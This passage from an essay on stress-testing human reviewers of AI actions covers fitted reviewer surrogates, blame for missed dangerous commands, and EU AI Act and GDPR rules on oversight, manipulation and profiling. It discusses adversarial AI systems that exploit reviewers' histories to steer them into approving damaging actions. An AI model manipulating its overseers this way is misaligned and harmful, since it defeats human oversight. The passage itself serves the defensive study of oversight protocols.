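Limiting access to reviewers' individual records also helps. Managers who decide on pay and promotion don't need these records to improve a protocol. The AI system under review shouldn't have live access to a reviewer's history either, unless its task requires it. Withholding that history removes much of a closed-loop adversary's advantage, though it doesn't affect an open-loop adversary.

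Independent custody is an even stronger safeguard. A university or another body that both employer and staff trust could hold the raw records, fit the surrogate and return only the model and group results. This takes time and money, and a surrogate fitted to very few reviewers may still reproduce one person's habits closely enough for colleagues to recognise them. The custodian would therefore have to check the model before handing it over.

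### Who is at fault for a missed command?

If a test shows that reviewers miss 35% of dangerous requests, the organisation may conclude that it needs better reviewers. Scholars of automation use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

The confirmation test is a good answer to this. Random assignment puts similar people in each group, so if one group misses 20% in ordinary sessions and the other misses 35%, the extra 15 points come from the session, and replacing the reviewers with similar people wouldn't help. The comparison doesn't explain the 20% missed in ordinary sessions, which could be due to individual carelessness, the difficulty of the task or the ordinary protocol.

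Some reviewers neglect their work, and a bad protocol doesn't excuse someone who approves everything unread. But stress tests are a poor way to identify them. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, a reliable decision about any one screener would have required hundreds of planted images. Reviewers who fear for their jobs can also protect themselves by refusing more requests, which distorts the results designers need. Employers could promise in writing to keep test results out of individual appraisals and deal with suspected negligence separately.

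### What European law says

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include certain systems used in employment and law enforcement, as well as safety components of some products. According to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply these systems in a form that enables overseers to understand their capacities and limitations, monitor them for anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

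Knowing about automation bias doesn't guarantee that a person will resist it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Under a rule with this focus, a company might warn its approvers about over-reliance, leave them to work through forty false alarms an hour, and then blame the one who missed the real danger. A stress test could show whether the warning helps approvers catch more errors.

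Companies also have few official standards to follow. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026) lists only one published harmonised standard for the Act, which covers quality management. A system that meets a harmonised standard counts as complying with the corresponding legal requirements.

Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The harm can be to somebody else, so steering an approver into allowing a damaging action could be illegal even if the approver loses nothing. A game in which people lose a few cents would be very unlikely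 to count as significant harm.

A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Being easy to steer isn't on that list, so a profile of susceptible reviewers wouldn't fall under this ban for that reason alone.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. *Recital 25*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that the aim is to respect the freedom of science and avoid undermining research. It adds that other AI systems used in research remain subject to the Act, and that all research must follow recognised ethical standards.

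The Act would therefore not normally cover a university that builds a surrogate and an adversary only for an experiment. If a company later used the same surrogate to evaluate its staff, the Act would apply, and the system would probably count as a high-risk use in employment. Lawmakers have postponed the obligations for areas including employment, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

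The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the dates for high-risk systems but did not change the research exclusions or the starting date of the manipulation ban.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Research exclusions (Article 2) and ban on manipulation (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 |
| Human oversight (Article 14), listed uses such as employment | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14), AI covered by product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |

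High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. For AI in some regulated products, the European Commission can limit requirements such as Article 14 where product law already gives at least equal protection.

The amended Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force, so its rules on profiling apply to reviewers' records. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal aspects of someone, including their performance at work, reliability or behaviour. A surrogate fitted to a named reviewer to predict their mistakes meets that definition. Replacing the name with a code doesn't change this if the employer can still link the code to the person.

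Under the GDPR, an employer can profile reviewers, but it needs a legal basis and has to tell them what the data are for. Consent is a weak basis at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, so an employer generally couldn't use a susceptibility score to remove a reviewer from their job automatically. Having a manager approve every recommendation unread wouldn't get around this restriction, because the human involvement has to be meaningful.
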